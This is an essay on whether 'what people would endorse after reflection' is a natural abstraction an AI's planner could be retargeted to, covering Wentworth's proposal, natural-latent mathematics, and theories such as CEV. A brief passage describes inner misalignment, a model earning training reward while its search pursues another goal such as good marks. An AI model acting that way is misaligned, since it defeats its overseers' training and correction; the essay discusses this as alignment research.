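# Whether Reflective Endorsement Is a Natural Abstraction That an AI's Search Could Be Pointed At

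## Retargeting a search, and what makes an abstraction natural

One proposal for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue goals people would want them to pursue, is to set a trained AI's goal directly instead of training it further. Engineers would look inside the AI, find the part that makes its plans, and set that part's goal to a concept the AI has already learned. For this to go well, the AI must hold a suitable concept in a form that engineers can find, and people must be content to live with a capable planner that pursues it. Whether "what people would endorse after ideal reflection" is such a concept is an open question.

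Suppose a town asks an AI to plan its next fifty years. The AI could aim for surface approval, meaning the plan residents would rate highest if they saw the options today, with the information they have now. It could aim for flourishing, as defined in advance by its engineers. That would be a fixed value concept, a goal that makes no reference to any process of reflection. Or it could aim for reflective endorsement, meaning the plan residents would endorse once they knew what each option leads to and had argued about it for a long time. These goals can favour different plans. Residents who would vote today to keep cars on the high street might, after enough thought, prefer the street without them. An AI following the engineers' definition of flourishing could recommend draining the town's river meadows, even if residents would never endorse that after reflection.

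### The proposal

John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on the mathematics of abstraction, sets out the direct route in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He complains that his colleagues describe elaborate schemes for aligning an AI, then add that the schemes would work much better with good interpretability tools, which reveal what a model's internal numbers stand for. If the tools were that good, he reasons, engineers could align the AI with them alone.

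Wentworth makes two assumptions. The first is that some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, so that the AI ends up with an internal concept for the intended target, such as human values, what the user intends, corrigibility (roughly, a disposition to accept correction), or the imitation of a human. The second is that training produces a general-purpose search inside the AI, a process that takes in a goal and looks for plans that score well on it. Researchers disagree about whether trained models contain such a search and whether its learned shortcuts would still work for a new goal, as the comments under his post show.

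Given both assumptions, engineers first identify the search and the model's internal representation of the target, which in the town's case is whatever pattern of activity stands for "what the residents would endorse". Then they rewire the search, or overwrite its input, so that it takes its goal from that representation. This moves the pointer, which is whatever determines the concept the search treats as its goal. They don't retrain the model towards the new goal. A planner of this kind would call its own search many times on smaller problems, such as how to keep a building site dry. According to a reply in the same comments, only the outermost call should get the new goal, and the smaller searches continue as before in service of it.

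Wentworth expects that engineers would probably have to write the target in the AI's internal concept-language, rather than find it ready-made in a list of concepts. For reflective endorsement that seems close to certain, because the target combines residents, verdicts and a hypothetical course of learning. He would also retarget the search repeatedly throughout training, while it is still half-formed, so that no AI with the wrong goal emerges in the meantime.

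If the method worked, it would remove the inner alignment problem, in which a model can earn reward for its behaviour in training while its internal search pursues something else. The town's AI, for example, might have learned to seek good marks from its trainers, and would then plan well only as long as good plans brought good marks. Setting the goal by hand would prevent this. It would not solve outer alignment, because somebody would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth would not want to try the method on a superintelligence in its current form, because a near miss in the choice of target would be fatal, and he would like a target that fails gracefully. He adds that the AI should cope well with ontology shifts, which are changes in the basic categories it uses to describe the world, because otherwise the target may stop making sense when those categories change.

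He guesses that "user intention" and "human mimicry" are more likely than "human values" to be easy to state in the AI's terms, but leaves it to experiment to determine which targets a model could express. His guess seems plausible for a model trained on human text, which gets constant practice at working out what a writer wants and what a person would write next, but no comparable practice at human values as a whole. His list doesn't include reflective endorsement. Like user intention, it concerns people's minds, but it refers to thoughts that nobody has had yet.

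Wentworth points out that if either assumption fails, many rival schemes would suffer too, and a system with no retargetable search might be less dangerous to begin with. This is somewhat reassuring about the risk, but it doesn't help a town that was hoping to use the method.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An abstraction is a compact summary that keeps only what matters for prediction. A water bottle contains something like a mole of particles, yet six numbers fix its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. Wentworth uses this example in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, where he divides the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims. The first is that the physical world has a broad class of abstractions on which many kinds of mind will converge under selection pressure. The second is that these are mostly the abstractions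 humans use. The third is that they come mostly from information that stays relevant at a distance.

He supports the last claim with a result he calls the telephone theorem. It applies to worlds like ours, where things directly affect only their neighbours in space and time. In such a world, noise wipes out all information over long distances except what is passed along almost perfectly. This is why a planner on the far side of town needs to know that a building is on fire but can ignore the motion of each molecule of smoke.

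He cites how children learn words as evidence. A baby who hears "apple" once or twice while an apple is present soon applies the word correctly. Yet there are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit pictures, and every way of sorting them into apples and non-apples is a possible meaning of the word. A learner with no prior leanings would need roughly 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. So the child must have a short list of candidate concepts before hearing the word, and if the world itself makes some concepts stand out, that explains where the list comes from.

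Wentworth connects this to values by observing that people care about things like trees and windows, and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields. If an AI shares these concepts, the space of goals that humans might have becomes far smaller. But even if the hypothesis is true, an AI could share every concept the residents would use to state their wishes and still have no concept of the wishes themselves. For example, "tree" may be a natural abstraction even if "the arrangement of trees this town would want" is not. *Convergence of abstractions*, a short research outline that discusses Wentworth's programme, claims only that a precise encoding of human values probably requires the abstractions humans use, which is much weaker than claiming that human values are one of those abstractions.

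### Natural latents

To say which abstractions are natural, the theory needs a test. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, as a doctor uses an infection to explain a fever and a cough. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the newest full statement of the conditions that such a variable must meet. Write the observations as X1, ..., Xn and the latent as L. The first condition is mediation:

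P(X1, ..., Xn | L) = P(X1 | L) × P(X2 | L) × ... × P(Xn | L)

In other words, once someone knows L, seeing some of the observations doesn't help them predict the rest. The second condition is redundancy. In its looser form, from an earlier post also called *Natural Latents* (2023), an observer can still recover L, at least approximately, when any one of the Xi is left out. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

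Suppose a coin's probability of landing heads, L, is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, and the coin is flipped 1,000 times. An observer who doesn't know L can learn a lot about the last flip from the first 999, because mostly heads would mean that L is almost certainly 0.8. Mediation holds exactly because, once the observer knows L, the first 999 flips provide no more information about the last.

Redundancy holds almost exactly. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. In 999 flips, the 0.8 coin produces about 599 more heads than tails on average, which puts the odds near 4^599 to 1, whichever flip is missing. The observer's average uncertainty about the bias falls from one bit before the first flip to below 10^-96 bits after 999 flips.

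Now let L be the parity of the flips, meaning whether the number of heads is even or odd. Parity is as definite as the bias and just as compact, a single bit, but it depends on every flip. If one flip is hidden, the observer can only guess that the coin landed on its favoured side, and will get the parity right 80 per cent of the time. If half the flips are hidden, the guess is hardly better than chance. So parity fails redundancy. It also fails mediation, because an observer who knows only the parity can still use some flips to learn the bias and so predict others. Two people who watched different stretches of the same sequence would agree about the bias but have no basis for agreeing about the parity.

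The exact number of heads fails both tests, though less obviously. Anyone who has the count and 999 of the flips can deduce the last flip, so the flips are not independent given the count. And 999 flips alone leave the count uncertain by one. The 2023 post works through the equivalent case for a die. The count's extra precision is detail about this particular sequence, not a finer measurement of the bias. An engineer who specified a target slightly too finely in a model's terms could make the same mistake and end up with a goal that no other learner would recognise.

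The 2025 paper strengthens the redundancy condition by requiring each observation to determine L by itself, so that H(L | Xi) ≤ ε for every i, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits and ε is a small permitted error. A single coin flip fails this condition because it leaves 0.72 of the original 1 bit. But if the flips are regrouped so that X1 is the first 500 and X2 is the last 500, each half determines the bias to within 10^-48 bits. Wentworth and Lorell group 1,000 die rolls in the same way, because their error bounds get worse as the number of observations grows. The drawback of regrouping is that a latent is natural only relative to some way of dividing the world into parts.

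Suppose a latent L mediates between two observations, X1 and X2, and another latent M can be read off each observation separately. Then L determines M, because both observations contain M and they share information only through L. The result also holds approximately. If the mediation condition has error ε1 and the redundancy condition has error ε2, knowing L leaves at most ε1 + 2ε2 bits of uncertainty about M. In the worked example, a coin may have any bias from 0 to 1, and M records whether heads or tails came out ahead in a batch of 1,000 flips. Seeing a second batch of 1,000 leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about M, nearly all of it from coins close to fair, so the bias determines M to within about 0.12 bits.

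It follows that any two natural latents over the same observations carry the same information, whoever uses them. Wentworth and Lorell describe this in terms of translation between Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about X1 and X2 but may explain them with different latents. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob uses, exactly when hers is natural. Hers must be natural because Bob could use X1 itself as his latent, or X2, and Alice's must be recoverable from either. The same reasoning applies with a resident of the town in Alice's place and the AI in Bob's. If the resident's concept is natural over observations they share, then whatever the AI uses to explain those observations also determines the value of the resident's concept, so engineers have something to look for.

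Many sets of observations have no natural latent. With two observations, an exact one exists only if some function of the first always equals some function of the second, and the observations are independent given that shared value. Temperature nearly meets this standard. Any medium-sized chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of it, and two chunks far enough apart share almost no other information.

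### Criticisms and replies

A sceptic can accept the mathematics and still doubt that the world makes learners converge. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) attributes the convergence to similarities among the learners. Its examples are thought experiments. In one, two systems with the same goal watch the same scene, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white camera, and only the first forms the concept "blue". In another, two systems play a game on a six-by-six grid of pixels, under equal pressure to keep their programs short. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, so it learns "top half" and "bottom half". The other scores points for a white rim around a black central square, so it learns "rim" and "middle". Without the pressure for short programs, a system might list what to do at each of the 36 pixels and form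 no abstraction. A defender can answer each case by adding a condition that the systems have similar senses, surroundings, constraints or goals. But with enough conditions, the hypothesis is reduced to the claim that identical systems form the same abstractions. Wentworth's example of babies also fits the sceptic's explanation, since infants have much the same brains.

A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* accepts only one of the provisos, that the systems must inhabit mostly the same environment. The commenter argues that different senses delay convergence but don't prevent it. Humans cannot see infrared or radio waves, but they formed both concepts as their abilities grew. Different goals and constraints should not matter in the end either, provided that they reward fairly general capabilities and the system attains those capabilities. The commenter concedes that the hypothesis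 would be false if such systems failed to converge. But they expect convergence because a system can reason correctly without natural abstractions only by using absurd amounts of computation, such as by simulating its surroundings at the quantum level.

This keeps the hypothesis from being trivial, and it excludes the pixel game, where a player never needs general capabilities. It also limits the claim to highly capable systems and to a common stock of concepts, from which weaker systems may draw different selections. Values need something more specific, because a planner can represent something without aiming at it. Another commenter suggests how one system's goals could enter another's stock of concepts. If both players are on the same board, each must learn the other's goals to predict its moves. The central square, which was only a feature of one player's scoring, is then part of the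 other player's environment. If human values enter an AI's concepts, they will presumably do so in the same way.

The second criticism came from the researchers who developed the theory. Their theorems assume that two agents make the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that agents who make nearly the same predictions can have very different latents. In its example, a channel takes in a million bits and puts out a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise, and each gives the other's view a probability of 2^-50. About 50 bits of evidence would bring either of them around to the other's view, so their predictions differ by about 50 bits in Kullback-Leibler divergence, the usual measure, which is small compared with a million. Yet Alice's natural latent is the full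 million bits and Bob's is empty, and each passes the tests with an error of about a billionth of a bit.

Some readers doubted that this was a defect, because fifty bits is strong evidence, and one short paper that decides between two theories of the brain may rightly change the concepts a neuroscientist uses. The authors still looked for repairs. One repair builds the latent by resampling, which means drawing each observation afresh given all the others. In the channel example, the resulting latents still differ greatly in content, but the two agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of a latent implies about the data. The authors proved a general bound for this construction but called it mediocre because it worsens as the number of variables grows. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) gives a partial result from the other direction: a latent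 that stays natural when the weights in a mixture change is also natural over each distribution in the mixture.

The 2025 paper avoids the difficulty by requiring exact agreement on the observations in question. In the discussion under the paper's forum version, a defender of the theory concedes that the theorems do not always hold when agreement is only approximate, although a variant built on Solomonoff's theory of induction does. The same page reports a fatal flaw in a supposed proof that whenever a natural latent with some randomness in it exists, a deterministic one exists too. Exact agreement is a demanding requirement for the town, where the AI is given the job because it predicts better than the residents do. One reader hoped that human concepts and those of a much cleverer AI would still map onto each other in any domain where the AI's advantage is small. That may be so, but it depends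 on the theorems holding under approximate agreement, which they do not always do.

A theorem about ideal Bayesian agents does not automatically apply to a neural network. When the AXRP interviewer asked in 2022 which agents should converge, Wentworth answered that the mathematics did not explicitly address the question yet. The 2025 paper offers reasons to expect convergence, but no proof. A system that has to pass information through a narrow internal channel should tend to represent the smallest variable that mediates, and a system that has to keep working when single inputs mislead it should tend to track what many inputs have in common. A natural latent fits both descriptions. Wentworth and Lorell also cite circumstantial evidence, such as human-interpretable structure inside networks and engineers' success in merging separately tuned models. These arguments and evidence make convergence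 on some concepts credible, but they do not single out any concept of value.

Even a concept that a network's internal state fully determines may be very hard to find there, because the theorems address how much information is present, not how hard it is to extract. Wentworth observes in the AXRP interview that a system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs, and behave optimally while everything in between looked like noise. He expects that pressure towards robust solutions rules this out in practice, which is reasonable but unproven. In the discussion of the 2025 paper, one author says that anyone who tries to apply the results directly to large language models is probably "very deeply confused", and that he plans to finish the theory of agency first. Natural latents would therefore currently give an engineer little help in finding the target in a trained model.

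Testing whether a value concept is natural also requires deciding what the observations are. For a gas, they are chunks of gas. A commenter on the 2023 post defends such divisions, arguing that an agent's sensors and actuators are in particular places, so the divisions mostly follow space and time. The observations are less obvious for what the town would endorse after long thought. They might be a resident's remarks in different years, votes, letters to the council, or quarrels with the neighbours. Redundancy would require separate batches of this evidence to point to the same considered verdict, as the two halves of the 1,000 flips point to the same bias. The obstacle, according to a comment on the 2025 paper, is that people often care about things that ordinary sensor readings do not come close to settling.

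## What reflective endorsement is, and how it differs from approval and from fixed values

Nobody can test whether "what the town would endorse after long thought" is a natural latent until the phrase refers to a definite quantity. One person is easier to start with than a town. Suppose Ruth asks an AI assistant to help her cut off her family. She is furious with her brother because she believes he told her employer about her illness, though a colleague did. She also complains, accurately, that her parents have belittled her for years. Twice before she has sworn never to speak to them again, and both times she rang her mother within a week. When her illness flares up, her parents drive her to hospital. She says "my family", but she has no quarrel with her grandmother.

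Reflective endorsement is the verdict a person would reach on something after a stated idealised process of learning and thinking. That makes it a function of four inputs:

verdict = E(person, moment, process, matter)

Reflective endorsement depends on four inputs. The person is the one whose verdict counts, and the moment determines which version of that person starts reflecting. The process is everything the person learns, hears and thinks about while reflecting. The matter is what the person finally judges. An assistant given only some of these inputs has to guess the rest, and different guesses lead to different advice.

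### Why all four inputs are needed

If nobody specifies whose endorsement counts, the assistant could consult Ruth's mother. Even with the same facts and time to think, her mother might reject a message that Ruth would endorse.

It matters when a person reflects, because reflection starts from the attitudes they already have. Ruth might endorse the break after five years without her family, or endorse reconciling after five years of cautious reconciliation. The assistant's choice tonight helps determine which of these attitudes she will have, so if the assistant may consult her later self, she could endorse either choice.

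The process often makes the largest difference. If Ruth only learns the facts, she forgives her brother but still breaks with her parents. If she also spends a year talking to friends and hearing her parents' side, she may want something less final. *Distinctions when discussing utility functions*, a forum post, numbers a person's values by how much deliberation lies behind them, from level 0 for initial intuitions up to level N. But two processes of equal length can differ in content. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay on the theory that idealised attitudes determine what is valuable, describes an imaginary novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that the novel would convert her too, and that she would then be glad she had read it, must decide whether her ideal reflection includes reading it.

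Reflective endorsement depends on what is being judged. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano compares assigning each possible world the value he would give it after idealised reflection with doing the same for each possible action. He suspects that actions are easier to judge, because worlds are so large and complex that evaluating them might require people to become very different from who they are. The drawback is that reflection on an action must trace its consequences at least as well as the AI can. After the same year of thought, Ruth might endorse a life at some distance from her parents, reject sending this message tonight, and still endorse having an assistant that writes what she asks for, because she wants to make her own mistakes.

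### Approval, intention, preference, welfare and fixed values

Comparing reflective endorsement with its rivals requires definite values for the four inputs. The person is Ruth, the moment is tonight, and the matter is what the assistant should do about her request. The process is a year of reflection with correct facts, long talks with friends and a fair hearing for her parents. We assume for this example that she would end the year wanting a temporary break from her parents, with the reasons stated, and no break with her brother.

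*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI could align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. The table adapts this list and adds surface approval and reflective endorsement.

| Goal | What determines the answer | What the assistant would do for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Surface approval | Her reaction tonight | Write a fierce final message and tell her she is right |
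| Instruction | The literal words of her request | Write a final message to the whole family, including her grandmother |
| Stated intention | What she means by those words | Write a final message to her parents and brother |
| Revealed preference | Her past behaviour | Hold the message back, since she has always rung her mother within a week |
| Informed preference | What she would want with correct facts and sound reasoning about means | Write a final message to her parents only |
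| Welfare | What is good for her | Advise her to keep enough contact to have help when she is ill |
| Fixed value concept (here, family unity) | The definition the engineers chose | Decline, and propose a reconciliation |
| Reflective endorsement | Her verdict after the stated year of reflection | Write to her parents only, asking for a year without contact and explaining why |

Surface approval and stated intention are easy to confuse because both depend on Ruth as she is tonight. Her intention is about the message, but her approval is a reaction to the whole reply, so flattery can raise her approval without improving the message.

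Ruth's past behaviour is a poor guide, for reasons Gabriel sets out. Many different sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, so her calls to her mother could express love, guilt or habit. People also adapt to bad circumstances and come to want less than they otherwise would. Ruth may call because she has stopped expecting anything better from a family.

Informed preference comes closest to reflective endorsement. As Gabriel defines it, informed preference is what a person would want if her information and her reasoning about means were corrected. He follows David Hume in holding that both corrections are compatible with any end. If Ruth wanted above all to hurt her parents, better information would help her hurt them more. Reflection can also change the end itself. *On the limits of idealized values* lists eight people whose present attitudes seem mistaken. Only Alfred's mistake is plainly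 instrumental, since he wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. Betty supports a cause passionately, but would reject her own feelings if she knew that they came from a wish to impress a friend. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't want it. The essay suggests that idealisation may owe part of its appeal to being mistaken for the correction of errors like Alfred's. That seems right, and it is a reason to distinguish informed preference from reflective endorsement.

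Welfare differs from both because it need not depend on Ruth's attitudes. Gabriel describes it as what is objectively best for a person, including health, security, relationships and self-worth, and he thinks people disagree about it less than they disagree about which ends are rational. Ruth might still decide, after long thought, that she would rather take a taxi to hospital than depend on people who belittle her, and so endorse something that is worse for her health.

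An assistant aimed at a fixed value concept gives the same advice whatever Ruth would come to think. If its engineers chose family unity, it would decline to write the message, and if they chose autonomy, it would write it at once. Nobody can change the assistant's goal by manipulating Ruth, but the engineers' mistakes become permanent.

### Idealised judgement in philosophy

Philosophers defined value through idealised judgement long before anyone proposed it as a goal for AI. Roderick Firth argued in 1952 that to call something right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. A summary of the theory from EPFL, a Swiss university, lists the observer's traits: knowledge of every nonmoral fact, the power to perceive or imagine everything, disinterest, dispassion, consistency, and normality in all other respects. Firth limits the knowledge to nonmoral facts because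 defining morality through an observer who already knew what was moral would be circular. In terms of the four inputs, he replaces Ruth with a judge who understands her feelings completely without favouring her over her mother. We would learn from that judge whether sending the message is right, but not what Ruth would come to think.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a process that real people can carry out, and called its result reflective equilibrium. Someone compares her general principles with her judgements about particular cases, and revises whichever she finds less convincing until they fit together. Ruth may believe that adults owe nothing to parents who belittled them, and also that a friend did wrong when he abandoned his difficult father, who was dying. She has to give up one of these beliefs or find a difference between the cases. She can reach equilibrium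 without knowing everything, and where she ends up can depend on the judgements she started with. According to *On the limits of idealized values*, some theorists think the equilibrium determines what is valuable, and others treat it only as evidence of it.

In the 1980s, Peter Railton separated the person who judges from the person who receives the advice. On his account, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. Without this separation, idealisation can produce useless advice. A fully informed Ruth might have endless patience and enjoy Sunday lunch with her parents. But she would know that the actual Ruth lacks that patience, and could advise her to stay away.

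Railton's perfected adviser might find the original person's life so inferior that it would recommend death, a worry that a reader's comment on Arbital attributes to the philosopher David Sobel. The commenter suggests giving the adviser only knowledge and skills that the original person could acquire with enough time and resources. This would make the adviser less alien, but it also shows that the adviser's recommendation can depend heavily on a detail of how the adviser is constructed.

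*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 2009; first published in 1989) gives the most general form of the definition, that a thing of the right kind is a value exactly when we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis then asks what valuing is, which kinds of thing are the right ones, which conditions are ideal, and who "we" are. The last three questions correspond to the matter, the process and the person. The first, about the attitude of valuing, also applies to Ruth, since she could endorse a temporary break without desiring one at all.

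These theories claim to explain what value is. *On the limits of idealized values* defines the view it examines as the claim that a thing is valuable relative to a person "if and only if, and because" she would favour it after idealisation. Anyone who uses reflective endorsement as a goal for an AI can drop the "because", since the assistant's target is the same whether Ruth's reflection creates the value of a temporary break or only detects it. The assistant still needs a process of reflection, and philosophers dispute whether any such process leads to a single answer.

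### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal for making idealised wishes an AI's goal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV; Yudkowsky, 2004). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist on AI alignment, begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Ruth's anger at her brother also rests on a false belief.

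CEV applies this idea to humanity as a whole. It asks what people would want if, besides knowing more, they thought faster and better, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. Yudkowsky illustrates the clause about character with Fred, who decides to kill Steve out of hatred while sincerely believing that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred's hatred would fade as he became more like the person he hopes to be, and he would then look back in horror, his volition does not include the murder. Because of the clause about developing together, CEV does not forecast what people would decide alone in a padded cell. Two further clauses let people's wishes govern the method, so that the process counts only the desires they would want it to count and can rewrite itself.

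Yudkowsky names three things that make such an extrapolation less trustworthy. Spread is unpredictability in the result. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain whether or not she got a banana. Distance is the difficulty of explaining the result to the person as she is now. As these grow, he wants the AI to become reluctant to act but to remain willing to prevent things. An 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake, for reasons no one can grasp today, would be a poor reason to fill the world with cheesecake but a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes that exist. Likewise, an assistant would need a more confident forecast to send Ruth's parents a reconciliation letter unprompted than to suggest that she wait until morning. He also thinks a human friend should not extrapolate beyond the point where Ruth would readily agree, because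 people are bad at such forecasts and too fond of managing other people's lives.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later encyclopedia article on the proposal, states the idealisation more compactly. Under it, people would have all the AI's knowledge, time to consider every argument, complete knowledge of themselves, and better self-control. The AI would act only where most existing humans, idealised in this way, would want the same thing. They might agree that nobody should deceive Ruth but have no common view on whether she should write to her parents. The AI would then leave that choice to her, much as it would leave people to choose their own pizza toppings in the article's example.

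The proposal is meant partly to let people agree on a question before anyone has the answer. In Arbital's example, two physicists disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI programmed with the other's figure, and a figure halfway between would satisfy neither, but both could accept an AI that follows sound rules of evidence. Similarly, people with different moral views might accept a rule for extrapolating everybody's wishes.

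A group's verdict also requires a rule for combining individual verdicts, and a bad rule could be disastrous. In a 2023 note added to the article, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's criticism of a bargaining scheme in which each person has some chance of becoming dictator if talks fail. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If talks failed, there would be a 99 per cent chance of heaven and a 1 per cent chance of hell, which is slightly worse than nothing. The 1 per cent could therefore demand the whole future in return for not creating hell.

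Yudkowsky objects to attempting CEV first, but he has not disowned it. The claim that he did so soon after publishing it, which commentators sometimes make, probably comes from a joke on the first page of the 2004 paper. He predicts there that the text will become obsolete within weeks, when he plans to have an unexpected insight, and then adds that it took two days but that the text is still roughly right. Arbital presents CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence for anyone who can reliably align one to a very complicated target. It recommends that the first such AI perform a limited task instead, because CEV requires open-ended autonomous action, refers back to itself, and relies on terms such as "know more" that are themselves complicated and full of value judgements. The article adds that CEV could be a good first target if there were unusually long to prepare and the concept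 turned out to be formally simpler than it looks. Anyone who hopes that reflective endorsement is a natural abstraction is hoping for something close to that second condition.

### Indirect normativity and humans reflecting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "indirect normativity" to mean specifying an AI's values through a process instead of listing them. This gives the AI a procedural target, a goal defined as whatever a specified process would output. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offers what he believes to be the first precise goal of this kind that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he does not consider it an adequate solution. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the proposal takes a mathematical model of one human brain and places it in a simulated environment, where it spends centuries thinking about what is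 good. The AI's goal is whatever utility function (a scoring of outcomes) the brain settles on.

This gives a person time and computing power but leaves her to improve her own character and knowledge. In the discussion under *Formalizing value extrapolation*, readers questioned whether she would stay sane. One suggested that a person confined for life with a moral question might answer wrongly out of spite, and another that she might use her unlimited computer for pleasure and never get to the question. The proposal's defender replied that she could first build herself a pleasant place to work and simulate some colleagues. He conceded that her values might change in other ways. For example, she might revise her views about how much hypothetical people matter after discovering that she was one. If the model started from Ruth as she is tonight, she would be in a rage when she began her centuries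 of thought.

*Humans Reflecting on HRH* idealises the process itself by letting the people in it redesign it. In each round, a human receives information from the world and the previous round's utility function, deliberates, and passes on a better utility function and a better method for the next round. The post argues that no achievable method could beat this by more than a constant factor, because anyone who could invent a better one would invent it inside the process and switch to it.

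The argument depends on early rounds preserving the ability to recognise improvements. If Ruth is furious throughout the first round, she may pass on a method that forbids any contact with her parents. Later rounds might then never reveal that hearing from them would have helped. The post doesn't guarantee that the process converges on human values, and in the discussion its defender worries that it could oscillate forever. A commenter adds that people might decide, on reflection, that a utility function is the wrong kind of output.

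### The idea, the model of revision and the verdicts

An AI could represent any of three things that people might loosely call reflective endorsement:

- (a) the bare idea of "what someone would endorse on reflection"
- (b) a working model of how people revise their views
- (c) the verdicts that reflection would reach

An AI can have the bare idea without a working model of revision, and it can have the working model without the verdicts.

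*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares Christiano's goal to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute. The comparison can go further. A person can understand the definition without knowing any method for counting primes, or know a method, such as crossing out the multiples of each prime in turn, and still never reach the total, because no computer could finish the job. We can still estimate the total without counting. The prime number theorem implies that about one in every 9 × 10^29 of those numbers is prime, although no known method could feasibly establish whether the total is odd or even. What Ruth would endorse may likewise be easier to predict in some cases than in others. Anyone who knows her can be confident that she would never endorse poisoning her parents, but it may be impossible for anyone to predict whether she would want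 a break of six months or a year.

A comment under *Formalizing value extrapolation* shows that a definition of reflective endorsement can contain very little information about what would be endorsed. Suppose an AI's goal refers to a particular person's verdicts but identifies her only by a cryptographic hash of her brain scan, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the scan. The definition still picks out one person. Human readers can guess that she would condemn torture because they know she is human, but an AI with only the definition could not work out even that. Christiano's defenders hope that an AI would fill the gap by watching people or asking them questions. It would then be using evidence outside the definition to learn how people judge and revise their judgments.

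An assistant can also have a good model of how someone revises her views without knowing what she would conclude. It might know that Ruth softens when someone apologises and digs in when someone presses her. It could still fail to predict what she would think after a year of conversations, because that depends on whether her father apologises in the spring. A comment on *Humans Reflecting on HRH* extends the point to superintelligences, whose predictions of what such a process would conclude would also be fallible.

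A model can contain verdicts without the process that would justify them. It could learn from books that people who reflect on slavery condemn it, and simply store that conclusion. A search aimed at a store of such conclusions would in effect have a fixed value concept as its goal, which would not change if Ruth learned something new. A search aimed at the bare idea of reflective endorsement would have a procedural target, but would depend on the rest of the model to work out what the idea implies. If an engineer finds a pattern of activity that appears whenever a character in a story "will regret this one day", that is some evidence that the model has the idea. The engineer would need different tests to learn whether the model can also predict how Ruth would change her mind, or what she would conclude.

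## The argument that predicting people requires the concept

The main reason to expect a capable model to represent what Ruth would endorse is that doing so would help it predict her. The argument has four steps:

1. A capable AI must predict people, because people wrote most of the text it learns from and people respond to what it does.
2. People revise their values in patterned ways.
3. A variable for where a person's values are heading therefore makes that person's words and actions cheaper to predict.
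4. Different models, all under pressure to predict efficiently, will form that variable.

The argument comes from the comments under Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). Wentworth looks for the smallest difference in belief that would explain why Yudkowsky is so much more pessimistic about AI than he is. His best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AIs to think in concepts alien to humans, at least where it matters. Wentworth gives perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this. If he is, any faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's terms would be very long, and engineers would need extreme precision to install it as a goal. Yudkowsky replies that he would not be surprised to find "electron" among an AI's concepts, but he expects much larger differences in concepts such as human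 values, whose boundaries depend on the internals of the mind using them.

In a response apparently written by Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher with a doctorate in physics, that dependence is a reason for hope. He argues that human behaviour depends on human internals just as human values do, so anything that predicts systems closely tied to human behaviour has to model those internals. People act enough like agents with goals that predicting them on that basis takes little computation. Bushnaq therefore expects efficient models to represent people's present values fairly explicitly. With less confidence, he expects the same of value trajectories, the paths people's values would take under further, somewhat coherent reflection. As he watches his cousin grow up, he finds it both possible and useful to have some idea of what the cousin will value when older and after more thought.

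This claim is weaker than saying that every intelligent species would arrive at human values. Another commenter on Wentworth's work compares a sphere with the shape of a human body. Most civilisations would have a concept of a sphere. Hardly any would think of the human shape unprompted, but any that dealt with humans would soon need a shorthand for it. Retargeting only requires systems dealing with humans to converge on the concept, because the models in question learn from human data. Bushnaq sees little reason for an AI's representations of human values to shape its own goals in a way people would like. He thinks they are useful to engineers who can find them and point a search at them.

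The first step is easy to accept. A system that only predicts how proteins fold can ignore people, but one that plans a town's next fifty years has to predict how the residents will behave. The other steps are more doubtful.

### How regularly people revise their values

If people changed their values at random, a variable for where those values were heading would predict nothing. *Value systematization* proposes one pattern, in which people replace separate values with simpler ones that generalise better. Ruth may feel that she should visit her grandmother, repay a friend who once lent her money, and defend a colleague who covered for her when she was ill. After some thought, she may conclude that she should stand by people who have stood by her. A predictor that modelled this tendency could guess what she would say about a case she had never considered. It could also predict that she would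 struggle to decide what she owes her parents, who belittle her but drive her to hospital.

The post compares systematisation with grokking, in which a neural network that has stopped improving on its training data suddenly does much better on new examples after further training. A common explanation is that training favours simple solutions. The comparison makes systematisation more plausible as a general feature of learning, but the post describes grokking only as the closest thing yet seen in AIs to the way people explicitly reorganise their beliefs.

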